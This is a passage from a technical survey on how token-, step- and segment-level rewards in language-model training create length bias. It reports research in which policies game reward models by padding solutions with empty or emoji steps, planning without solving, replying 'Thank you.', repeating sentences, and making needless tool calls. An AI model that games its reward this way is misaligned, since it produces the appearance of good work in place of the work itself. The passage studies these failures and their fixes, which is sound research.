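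The study measured how well the models rank complete responses, so it doesn't show whether their individual token rewards are accurate or what a policy would learn from them. The theory suggests that an implicit model easily learns surface patterns like the fixed phrase "Certainly", so it may give the phrase more weight relative to the meaning of the answer. But the reward is less likely to carry over to "Of course" or "Absolutely". A policy trained on the implicit model's rewards might therefore overuse one phrase, while an explicit reward model could lead it to overuse many similar eager openings.

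### How a sum over tokens can track length

Adding up token rewards also adds up their errors. If every token's log-ratio is 0.05 too high and $\beta$ is 0.1, the total reward is 0.5 too high for a 100-token response and 2.5 too high for a 500-token response. This error favours long responses, or short ones if the log-ratios are too low. Many explicit reward models that output one number for the whole response also favour length, but their errors don't automatically grow with each token.

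Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, describe the same problem in DPO's training loss, which compares the summed token rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. When the preferred response is much longer, its extra tokens can make the difference in reward look too large, and when it is shorter, the difference can look too small. They conclude that DPO favours length beyond any length bias in the data.

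To test this, they took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the winner was always longer than the loser and one in which it was always shorter. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu2 model on each set. Their correction, SamPO, randomly picks as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one has, and sums only those. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of maths, knowledge and instruction following. The starting model averaged 49.7.

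| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Winner always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Winner always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO collapsed when the preferred responses were always shorter, but training with SamPO on the same pairs prevented almost all of the damage. SamPO changes only how the token-level rewards are summed, so the sum must cause much of the problem.

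The sum explains less of the growth in response length. On AlpacaEval 2, the Tulu2 model's average response grew from 262 to 372 tokens with DPO and to 339 with SamPO, so the correction removed only about 30 per cent of the growth. It also raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.0 to 17.6 per cent. With a smaller model, SamPO cut dialogue responses from 250 to 113 tokens but lengthened summaries from 54 to 70, so the sum evidently doesn't always make responses longer. GPT-4 judged both sets of SamPO responses better than DPO's.

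Lu and colleagues consider this dependence on length unique to DPO, because RLHF normally uses a single number as its reward. RTO uses DPO's sum over tokens in reinforcement learning, which may be why it needs a response-level score to keep lengths reasonable. SamPO's correction doesn't transfer directly to RTO, because the correction compares two finished responses, while RTO trains with PPO, which collects rewards from one response at a time.

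### Token rewards that change during training

Implicit token rewards also change during training. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary DPO and tracked the token rewards on 200 examples across 15 checkpoints. Only 56 per cent of the tokens with the largest rewards, positive or negative, were the same early and late in training. RTO uses a frozen DPO model, so stopping DPO earlier or later could change which tokens PPO reinforces most.

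Se-DPO multiplies each token's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a weight that changes as the model trains, and it doesn't use reinforcement learning. A small network computes the weight from the size of the token's implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that point. The weights in each response average one. These weights shifted even more during training than the rewards did. Early and final weights had a correlation of 0.49, and the top fifth of tokens by weight overlapped by 33.6 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

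Earlier research had found large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks. Zhao, Wang and Wu suggest that this was noise from early in training, because the ranking of tokens becomes stable later. But they measured stability by comparing each checkpoint with the last one, so agreement had to be perfect by the end, when the last checkpoint was compared with itself. A stable ranking can also be wrong. If the preference data favours "Certainly", longer training should make that word's reward more consistent, not remove it.

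The results for trained models are mixed. The table compares versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on pairs that the reward model ArmoRM had labelled. In the "frozen weights" version, the token weights stop changing after a short warm-up. Zhao, Wang and Wu give no length-controlled result or average length for this version.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled | Average length | MT-Bench rating (out of 10) |
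|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 38.2% | 1,837 | 8.2 |
| Frozen weights | 41.2% | – | – | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 47.4% | 2,215 | 6.9 |

Se-DPO's responses were 21 per cent longer than DPO's, but length explains little of its higher win rate, since controlling for it only reduced Se-DPO's lead from 9.8 to 9.2 points. The lower MT-Bench rating is stronger evidence against a general gain in quality. In a similar run with labels from another reward model, Se-DPO scored at least 9.4 on writing, role-play, science and the humanities, but only 3.9 to 4.6 on maths, reasoning and coding. Token weighting may have improved the qualities that judges notice in open-ended answers while making answers less correct. Confirming this would require DPO's ratings by subject and a measure of each artifact at equal KL divergence.

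### Length bias in process reward models

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, found a length bias in process reward models trained on correctness labels, even though such labels ought to leave less room for artifacts. They lengthened the steps of maths solutions, either by repeating each step or by having a language model, DeepSeek-V3, reword it at greater length without correcting any mistakes. The process reward models tended to score the longer versions higher. In a manual check of 300 reworded sentences, 95.3 per cent kept their meaning, so changes in correctness can't explain much of the difference in scores.

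Zheng and colleagues describe the bias with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. Ideally, only a step's correctness would influence its predicted reward, but in their graph its length and minor factors such as fluency do too. Length and correctness can also be correlated in the training data, since very short steps often fail to express valid reasoning. A model trained only on correctness labels can therefore learn to use length as a shortcut, even without preference data or annotators who like long answers.

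Their correction, CoLD (Counterfactually-Guided Length Debiasing), aims to remove the part of the score that would remain if the step had the same length but its correctness no longer counted. It uses a second, smaller model called the bias estimator. This model reads a scrambled version of the step, so that it can pick up length and style but little of the reasoning. The two models train together on correctness labels, with extra terms that push the process reward model's scores to be uncorrelated with length and the bias estimator's output to be strongly correlated with it. The corrected score of a step $s$ is

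$$r^*(s) = r(s)\,\sigma(b(s)) - c\,\sigma(b(s)) - \alpha\,\ell(s),$$

where $r$ is the process reward model's score, $b$ is the estimator's output, $\ell$ is the step's length, and $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the correction.

The formula fits the causal argument only loosely. Its first two terms equal $(r-c)\,\sigma(b)$, so a larger bias estimate $b$ lowers the score if $r$ is below $c$ but raises it if $r$ is above $c$. The training terms also reward a strong correlation between $b$ and length, whether positive or negative, so $b$ may fall as steps get longer. The experiments are therefore better evidence for CoLD than its derivation is.

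In the main test, a process reward model chose the best of 16 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-70B wrote eight of the solutions, and the other eight were lengthened versions of them. The reward model was trained on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for the correctness of individual steps.

| Correction | Accuracy of chosen solutions | Average length |
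|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 555.7 |
| Length penalty only | 44.8% | 495.1 |
| Bias estimator and joint training, no length penalty | 48.2% | 494.9 |
| Full CoLD | 49.2% | 313.2 |

Training the two models together produced most of the gain in accuracy, and then adding the penalty produced most of the reduction in length. That reduction is larger in this test than it would be in normal use, because half of the solutions were padded copies, and choosing an original over its copy shortens the result without changing the answer. This can't explain the gain in accuracy, which requires choosing a solution with a different answer.

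Several corrections designed for response-level reward models did worse. Three lowered MATH500 accuracy to between 39 and 43 per cent and led to longer responses being chosen than with no correction.

CoLD also led EurusPRM-Stage1, an implicit reward model that learned from labels for whole responses and computes step rewards from log-ratios, to choose shorter solutions. With the Llama solutions, the average length of its choices fell from 546.6 to 282.1, and accuracy rose from 49.0 to 50.6 per cent. With solutions from a smaller model, its choices again became shorter, but accuracy fell from 43.2 to 42.0 per cent. Removing length bias can thus reduce accuracy slightly, perhaps because length partly predicts whether a solution is right.

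Zheng and colleagues also tested CoLD in reinforcement learning. They added it to another process reward model, ReasonFlux-PRM, and used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 policy with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH500, the policy trained with CoLD was more accurate and wrote shorter solutions than the one trained without it, though they show this only in a chart, without exact figures. The experiment suggests that length bias in step scores makes the policy's solutions longer and that correcting the scores reduces this effect. Both policies learned from process rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether a response-level reward would have produced longer or shorter solutions.

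Fein and colleagues found that four of their five preference-trained reward models penalised padded maths solutions, which they attribute to curated training data. The process reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested had no such correction. The comparison is rough, but for length, careful debiasing may matter more than the granularity of the reward or the choice between preference and correctness labels.

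## Adding up rewards over tokens and steps

A developer whose reward model scores every step must also choose how to combine the scores. That choice can create or remove a reward for length, even if the scores themselves are unbiased. Suppose one solution has five steps, another has ten, and both average 0.6 per step. Summing the scores gives the shorter solution 3 points and the longer one 6, while averaging gives both 0.6. Taking the minimum gives each solution the score of its worst step, so an extra step can lower the reward but never raise it.

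The policy can exploit these differences because it decides when to stop writing. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that this differs from classic reinforcement learning, where the environment usually ends an episode.

The table compares four versions of a solution, using hypothetical scores of 0.9 for each correct step and 0.2 for each wrong one. The last column shows the total after subtracting 1 from every score.

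| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Sum, with 1 subtracted per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct steps, then a wrong one | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| The same, plus seven easy correct steps | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.2 | −1.7 |
| The same three steps with the mistake fixed | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Only the first step | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Padding the flawed solution with easy steps raises the sum three times as much as fixing it does. Padding raises the mean 70 per cent as much as fixing does, because the easy steps dilute the bad one. It does not raise the minimum. But under both the mean and the minimum, a solution that stops after one step scores as high as a complete one. When every score is negative, stopping early gives the highest sum.

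### Where zero lies

With a response-level reward, subtracting 1 from every score changes nothing, because every response loses the same amount. If step rewards are summed, the same subtraction takes ten points from a ten-step response and one from a one-step response. This is a particular problem for preference-trained reward models, because their zero point is arbitrary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the average score of the policy's responses.

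That correction works when each response gets one score, but it doesn't set the zero point for segment scores. Yin and colleagues train their segment-level reward model on the average of the segment scores. Adding a constant to every segment's score leaves the difference between two averages unchanged, so the preference data can't determine the constant. But PPO sums the segment rewards, so the constant would be added once per segment. Such methods therefore need to normalise segment rewards before adding them up.

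*ProRL* (2026), a method for recommender systems that plan a path of several items, subtracts the average step reward from every step. In the opening example, solutions with five and ten steps would then both earn zero on average. This removes the incentive to add average steps, but adding easy ones still raises the total reward. If the average is 0.6, each step that scores 0.9 adds 0.3.

Discounting later rewards also limits the sum. If each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, steps worth 0.6 each can never add up to more than 6 points. With a single reward at the end, the same discount shrinks the score of long responses and so favours short ones. RLHF rarely uses such a discount.

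### What happened when training summed step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested summed step scores in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on maths problems. Every run rewarded correct final answers, and some runs added scores from a reward model. One reward model scored whole solutions and another scored steps, and both learned from correctness labels. A larger model continued the solution eight times from each step, and the step was labelled correct if any continuation reached the right answer.

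| Reward | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Correct final answer | 30.6% |
| Correct answer, plus one score for the solution | 30.6% |
| Correct answer, plus the sum of step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer, plus clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer, plus differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Correct answer, plus clipped differences | 31.4% |

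The figure for summed step scores comes from the first of five epochs, because accuracy fell further in later ones. The policy had learned to add steps that contained just one word or an emoji. One solution reached a return of 146.42. The reward model gave several of these empty steps only 0.12 to 0.20 points, far less than it gave real steps, but when scores are summed, even a score of 0.12 raises the return.

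Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. Good steps then get zero reward and bad ones get a negative reward, so repeating steps can't raise the return. The second correction rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. When training adds up these differences from any step onward, the later scores cancel, leaving only that step's score.

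The differences work because reward-to-go excludes earlier rewards. A better step raises its own reward-to-go but lowers the previous step's reward by the same amount, so the total for the whole solution depends only on its first step and its final answer. The same hindsight effect can bias redistributed rewards, but here it gives every step a useful signal.

The step scores all came from the same reward model at the same granularity, yet accuracy ranged from 11 to 31 per cent depending on how training combined them. The collapse therefore doesn't show that step-level credit is harmful in itself. The step scores didn't help much after the corrections either, as the best version beat the plain answer check by less than a point.

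Gao and colleagues also scored artificial solutions that repeated a step or a sentence. Even with a fixed penalty per step, solutions with repeated steps had higher returns than the original. Normalising by length could favour a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough. A penalty only works if it exceeds the reward for an empty step, which varies from step to step.

### Using the worst step as the return

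Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) begin *Stop Summation* with a mismatch. People who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions usually judge each solution by its lowest step score, while reinforcement learning adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training as well. If step $w$ has the lowest score of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

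Every step up to the worst one shares the blame for it, and later steps get zero because they didn't affect the minimum. To obtain this return from standard code, which adds rewards up, PURE first multiplies each score by a softmax weight:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

The weights add up to one, and lower scores get larger weights. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step gets all the weight, so the weighted sum becomes the minimum score.

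Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a nine-step attempt to rotate a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution, and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. The last column shows the formula's results with $T = 0.1$, the value they used in training.

| Step | Score | Return under the sum | PURE, $T = 1$ | PURE, $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
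| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

At the lower temperature, the first seven steps get almost the same return whether they are right or wrong. PURE therefore gives coarser credit than summing the rewards does. It behaves much like a response-level reward that stops at the worst step, so its success is weak evidence for fine-grained credit.

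The process reward model learned from PRM800K's human correctness labels, not from preferences. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy, training with the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five maths benchmarks had dropped from the starting model's 39.5 to around 30. Training with the minimum remained stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as training with answer checks in about 30 per cent as many steps. But at step 270 the policy began to exploit the process reward model, and its reward kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. This happened in every run that used process rewards alone.

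### Three failures and their causes

When the step rewards were summed, the policy learned to plan without solving. In the table, the planning steps have large positive returns and all the solution steps have negative ones, so training makes planning more likely and solving less likely. The process reward model had scored the steps sensibly, since planning offers few chances to make a mistake, but summing those scores rewarded the policy for only planning.

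A different mistake led the policy to write its whole answer as one huge step. Cheng and colleagues were scoring each answer by its minimum step reward, and they subtracted a baseline from every step, equal to the other answers' average reward per step. Suppose the other answers earn 0.6 points over six steps, or 0.1 per step. A ten-step answer that also earns 0.6 loses a full point and ends at −0.4, while a one-step answer with the same reward loses 0.1 and ends at +0.5. A similar subtraction works well in *ProRL* because its total grows with every step. PURE's total doesn't grow, so the subtraction penalizes each step. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem with a baseline that doesn't depend on how many steps an answer has.

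In the third failure, the policy replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a polite phrase, which contains no error, can score well even if no solution follows. Taking the minimum doesn't prevent this, because a reply with one harmless step has no lower-scoring step. This was the failure at step 270, and Cheng and colleagues consider it unavoidable with process reward models of this design.

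To fix this, Cheng and colleagues added a reward for correct final answers on 800 of the 8,000 training problems. The average score rose to 53.3, the best result for this policy. They report 49.3 for process rewards alone, but the five scores they list average 48.3, the same as for answer checks on every problem. Most of the improvement comes from one competition benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average on the other four rose by only 0.6 points. Two other policies also did better with both rewards than with either alone, by 2 to 4 points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the increase in this policy's average.

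Checking solutions against known answers doesn't prevent every failure. In another run with both rewards, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, and training collapsed at step 365. A few long, repetitive solutions had ended in the right answer and passed the check, and within five updates the policy had learned to repeat itself. The process reward model didn't penalize the repetition, because its training data contained nothing like it.

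### Mean against minimum

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) directly compared the mean and the minimum of step scores in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical multiple-choice questions without using the correct answers. A medical process reward model scored each step's correctness, and GRPO gave every token of a response the same advantage, computed from either the mean or the minimum score. Credit assignment was equally coarse in both runs, and only the rule for combining scores differed.

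With the minimum, accuracy rose to 8.5 points above the starting model's, and the reward levelled off around 0.74. With the mean, the reward climbed to nearly 1.0, but accuracy fell to 0.9 points below the starting model's. Fan and colleagues attribute this to dilution by easy steps, as in the padded solution above. Their explanation fits the reward and accuracy curves, but the curves don't show which steps the policy added. The result does show that a policy can exploit step scores even when training never assigns credit to individual steps.

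Other methods limit the reward for length more directly. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies a score for useful steps by a factor that shrinks slowly as the number of steps grows. Because the factor is multiplied rather than added, a short answer gains only if its steps remain useful. *Cliff* (2026) considers giving some credit to the part of a wrong solution that comes before the first mistake. The policy can't gain by lengthening that part if the net credit per token is zero or less. With the values seen in training, this requires a very small credit, and the main experiments set the credit to zero. The paper adds that lengthening the correct part is a problem only if the extra text is padding, since the method is meant to encourage longer valid reasoning.

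### When step rewards outweigh the result

Removing the sum doesn't remove every incentive to write more. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, use a large language model to mark the wrong steps in a solution. Each token then gets the reward

$$R_t = C\,v - P\,e_t,$$

where $v$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $e_t$ is 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step. Training compares each token's reward with the average over all tokens in a group of answers, and doesn't add up the rewards of later tokens.

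With $C = 2$ and $P = 1$, a token in a wrong step of a correct solution gets 1 point, which is more than the 0 points for a token in a sound step of a failed solution. With $P = 5$, it gets −3 points, so a correct solution with one faulty step can score lower than a failed one made of sound steps. When Xie and colleagues raised $P$ from 1 to 5 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell from 19.1 to 15.1 per cent on OlympiadBench and from 23.9 to 16.6 per cent on AMC23. Answers grew longer and the average reward per token rose as the policy wrote long strings of simple, correct steps.

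Dilution probably explains part of this. A 20-token mistake lowers the average reward per token by 1 point in a 100-token answer, but by only a quarter of a point in a 400-token answer. Longer answers aren't always a bad sign, though. With the usual weights, a 7-billion-parameter policy also wrote longer answers than one trained with GRPO on answer checks, and its average maths score was up to 3.8 points higher. The experiment with $P$ varied the size of the penalty but not the granularity, so it shows what happens when process rewards dominate, not what finer credit does by itself.

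In October 2026, Zhao, Cao and Hu found a similar conflict in agents that edit film trailers (*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with GRPO for 50 updates. All runs in the table used a reward for the finished edit. Two also used a process reward, for which a language model judged every turn (each action the agent took). The weight of the process reward stayed at 0.5 in one of these runs and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 in the other. "Fine Cut" is the longest task, in which the agent adds sound and transitions.

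| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts that ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| With process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| With process reward, phased out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent looked at more frames and called more tools, but often ran out of budget before delivering an edit. A likely cause is that each turn's score didn't account for using up the budget. Another look at the footage can seem sensible at every turn, and only the outcome reward reflects the failure to deliver an edit. Long attempts didn't collect a larger sum from their extra turns, because the method compared each turn only with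 the same-numbered turn in other attempts.

Phasing out the process reward kept much of the extra inspection and gave the best overall score. Zhao, Cao and Hu chose the interval after seeing where the first run went wrong, so the schedule may not suit other tasks. Even the fixed process reward improved Fine Cut. The starting model's attempts at that task mixed good and bad turns more than on any other, and a shared advantage is least accurate in such attempts.

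The fixed-weight run resembles amplification as defined earlier, because tool calls tripled compared with the outcome-only run while the overall score rose by less than half as much. But the process reward also added a second judge's opinions, so the runs differed in the information in the reward as well as its granularity. They also stopped at different KL divergences.

### Applying this to preference-trained reward models

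Sums, means and minimums work the same way on any scores, including those from preference-trained models, but the specific failures are less certain to carry over. In these experiments, the step scores came from correctness labels or from language models acting as judges, and the policies exploited empty steps, planning and unnecessary tool calls. None of the experiments measured flattery, stock phrases or list formatting, or compared dense and response-level rewards derived from the same preferences. Preference training could strengthen the length incentive, because the learned reward's zero point is arbitrary, or weaken it, if annotators had marked down rambling answers.

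The remedies also depend on a reliable reward for the final result, which preference data lacks. Cheng and colleagues relied on known answers, and the video-editing agent finished its training on a reward for the completed edit. A developer using preference data could phase out segment rewards and finish with a response-level score, but that score may also reward artifacts.

Taking the minimum of the sentence scores can block an artifact confined to one sentence, but not one spread over the whole reply. Suppose a reply has two sentences that each score 0.5, and the policy adds an opening line of praise that scores 0.9. The sum rises from 1.0 to 1.9 and the mean from 0.5 to 0.63, but the minimum stays at 0.5. An eager tone that adds 0.1 to every sentence raises the minimum as well. Using the minimum also assumes that a response is only as good as its weakest part. That is reasonable for a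 proof, where one false step can ruin the result, but a reply can still be helpful with a clumsy sentence. If a dull transition scored lowest, improving the sentence that answers the question would not raise the reward.

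## Choosing the unit of reward: tokens, segments, sentences or whole responses

Developers who train a reward model to score parts of a response must also choose the size of those parts. Smaller parts place each reward closer to the words that earned it, but a very small part may have too little meaning to judge. Yin and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 uses tokens such as "Brit", "cod" and "redd", whose contribution depends on what comes next. They propose segments of a few words as a compromise, while Chen and colleagues favour sentences because people judge answers in units of about that size.

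Yin and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of units so far. They trained policies with token, segment, sentence and whole-response rewards learned from preference data, and reported how long the answers became.

### Cutting the text where the next word is hard to guess

A phrase usually becomes easy to predict once it has begun. After "the Sierra Nevada mountain", the word "range" is a safe guess, but the word after "range" is not. Yin and colleagues therefore start a new segment wherever the starting model is uncertain about the next token. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

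$$H_i = -\sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<i})\,\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Token $i$ begins a new segment if $H_i$ exceeds a cutoff, which they set to 1.75 for most experiments. With natural logarithms, that is the uncertainty of a choice among about six equally likely tokens. The resulting segments average a few words each. A lower cutoff of 1.5 cut the text more finely and produced a weaker policy.

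In the same code, a cutoff of 1,000 turns the whole response into one segment, and a cutoff of zero gives every token its own reward. For sentences, the code splits the text at punctuation, including commas and colons, so many of these "sentences" are clauses.

Each type of unit has its own reward model, trained on the same large collection of public preference datasets. Each model trains on the average of its unit scores, while PPO adds them up. The method splits each segment's reward evenly among its tokens.

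### Length and win rate under each unit

The table shows results for three starting models. AlpacaEval lengths are in characters and Arena-Hard lengths in tokens.

| Starting model and unit | AlpacaEval length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini, before training | 1,473 | 14.4% | 18.9% | 490 | 25.1% |
| Response | 2,164 | 29.1% | 27.1% | 623 | 31.3% |
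| Sentence | 2,626 | 32.9% | 25.6% | 671 | 32.8% |
| Segment | 2,257 | 34.5% | 31.1% | 593 | 34.0% |
| Token | 1,940 | 26.5% | 27.8% | 533 | 27.2% |
| Phi3.1-mini, before training | 1,271 | 10.2% | 14.9% | 476 | 14.5% |
| Response | 1,542 | 14.8% | 19.4% | 524 | 19.5% |
| Segment | 1,795 | 23.9% | 26.2% | 585 | 28.5% |
| Token | 1,687 | 19.3% | 22.5% | 525 | 23.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 1,221 | 9.5% | 16.3% | 469 | 10.4% |
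| Response | 2,218 | 21.0% | 21.2% | 513 | 18.7% |
| Segment | 2,264 | 28.6% | 25.1% | 616 | 30.4% |
| Token | 1,744 | 20.9% | 23.8% | 622 | 26.0% |

Smaller reward units do not consistently produce longer answers. On Phi3-mini, sentence rewards made AlpacaEval answers 78 per cent longer, while token rewards made them 32 per cent longer, a smaller increase than with response-level reward. On Phi3.1-mini, token rewards gave longer answers than response-level reward. On Llama-3-8B, they gave shorter answers on AlpacaEval but longer ones on Arena-Hard, so even for a single policy, which reward gives longer answers depends on the prompts.

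Sentence-level rewards show the clearest sign of a length artifact. Phi3-mini's raw AlpacaEval win rate was 3.9 points higher with sentence-level rewards than with response-level reward, but its length-controlled win rate was 1.5 points lower. Yin and colleagues conclude that segment rewards improve training without this kind of length hacking. The Phi3-mini results support that conclusion, but on the other two models, segment rewards led to the longest AlpacaEval answers of any reward unit.

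Those longer answers were also better, so the added length has to be weighed against the gain in quality. The next table shows how many characters each policy added per point gained in length-controlled win rate.

| Starting model | Response | Sentence | Segment | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini | 85 | 173 | 64 | 52 |
| Phi3.1-mini | 61 | – | 47 | 55 |
| Llama-3-8B | 204 | – | 119 | 69 |

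By this rough measure, segment and token rewards added less length per point of quality than response-level reward on all three models, while sentence rewards added twice as much. For Llama-3-8B on Arena-Hard, however, token rewards added about ten tokens per point and response-level reward about five. Yin and colleagues don't report KL divergence, so the policies may have moved different distances from their starting models.

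Maths problems measure quality without relying on a judge's taste. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Phi3-mini solved 81.6 per cent before training. Response-level reward lowered this to 77.8 per cent, while sentence, segment and token rewards raised it to 84.1, 86.7 and 87.3 per cent. The average over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning barely differed between units of reward, so the benefit seems specific to maths.

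### How much the other choices matter

Yin and colleagues also varied other parts of the method on Phi3-mini, and some of these changes affected length and quality more than the choice of unit did.

| Version | AlpacaEval length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full segment method | 2,257 | 34.5% | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| Segment-level model, one score at the end | 2,079 | 28.2% | 27.2% | 30.9% |
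| Response-level model, used to score segments | 691 | 6.5% | 14.4% | 11.1% |
| No normalisation | 2,446 | 24.1% | 19.6% | 29.9% |
| Same mean and spread for all segments | 2,420 | 22.1% | 17.3% | 31.3% |
| Mean and spread of final segments | 2,551 | 24.7% | 20.3% | 29.2% |
| Whole segment reward on one token | 2,666 | 34.5% | 26.0% | 39.1% |
| Whole segment reward on every token | 1,795 | 23.5% | 26.3% | 23.0% |

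The first two rows use the same reward model, so they isolate the effect of granularity better than the comparison between units does. Rewarding each segment instead of giving a single score made answers 9 per cent longer on AlpacaEval and 4 per cent shorter on Arena-Hard, and it raised GSM8K accuracy from 78.6 to 86.7 per cent. The total rewards still differ because the single score is an average while the segment rewards are summed, and summing can itself reward length.

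Scoring segments with a response-level reward model cut answers to 691 characters, less than half their original length, and made the policy worse than it was before training. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that segment rewards need a segment-level model. A response-level model may score all unfinished text below zero, which would reward stopping early and explain the short answers, but the published results don't include the scores.

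Normalisation matters because a segment's typical score depends on where it appears. Responses often open with greetings and similar phrases, which tend to score low. If training subtracts the same average from every segment, these openings become heavily penalised, and Yin and colleagues warn that the result is an "impolite" model. Their normaliser instead fits a separate mean and standard deviation for each position:

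$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma.$$

Here $p$ is the segment's position divided by the number of segments, and the other symbols are constants fitted to example responses. The simpler alternatives made answers 7 to 13 per cent longer and lowered the length-controlled win rate by 11 to 14 points. By comparison, the best and worst units in the main Phi3-mini experiment were 5.5 points apart.

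This normaliser could also preserve an artifact. The reward model gave stock openings low rewards, and the normaliser removes much of that penalty by comparing an opening only with other openings. One of the four sample answers that Yin and colleagues print from their segment-trained policy begins with "Certainly!", but they print no matching answers from other versions, so the normaliser may not be the cause. The position $p$ also depends on the length of the finished response, so the normalised rewards also rely on hindsight.

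The last two rows compare putting a segment's whole reward on one token with splitting it evenly across the segment's tokens. Both methods give the same total, so the best policy is the same. But putting the reward on one token made answers 18 per cent longer than the even split did, with an identical raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate 5 points lower. In this comparison, the denser reward produced shorter answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that long answers contain a few very negative segments, and that the zeros on other tokens dilute their effect. But adding zeros doesn't change a sum, so the difference must come from PPO's advantage estimates or from chance.

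Giving every token its segment's whole reward multiplies that reward by the number of tokens in the segment, which magnifies penalties as well as bonuses. Answers shrank to 1,795 characters, probably because the penalties for bad segments in long answers became too strong.

### Rewards for repeated sentences

In one example from Yin and colleagues, a policy in training answered a question about earthquakes and then repeated its closing sentence about tectonic plates several times. The segment-level reward model gave the repeated sentences consistently low rewards, but the token-level model still gave high rewards to some of their tokens, even in the second repeat. In an ordinary answer about Buddhism, the token-level model often rewarded only a few letters of a word.

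With such a reward model, the policy can get a higher reward by repeating itself. But the Phi3-mini policy trained on token rewards wrote the shortest answers of the four, so the flaw didn't lead to general padding there. Counting repeated sentences in each policy's answers would be a better test than one chosen example.

The comparison between units has other weaknesses. Each unit has its own reward model, so longer answers could result from what that model learned rather than from where it placed the rewards. The PPO settings also differed slightly, with a looser limit on changes to the value estimates for segments and tokens than for whole responses. Yin and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so small differences in length may be due to chance. They also measured no artifact other than length, and a policy could write shorter answers while using more bold text, lists or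 flattery.

### Sentence rewards with the same total

A second comparison includes a cleaner test of granularity. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, score each sentence by how much it changes the score of the text so far, then combine the changes into a score for the response:

$$\hat r(c_i) = r(x,c_1,\dots,c_i) - r(x,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}), \qquad r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,\hat r(c_i).$$

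Here $c_i$ is the $i$th sentence and $w_i$ is a learned weight. If the weights were equal, the intermediate scores would cancel, leaving an ordinary response-level model. The reward model learns from whole-response preferences.

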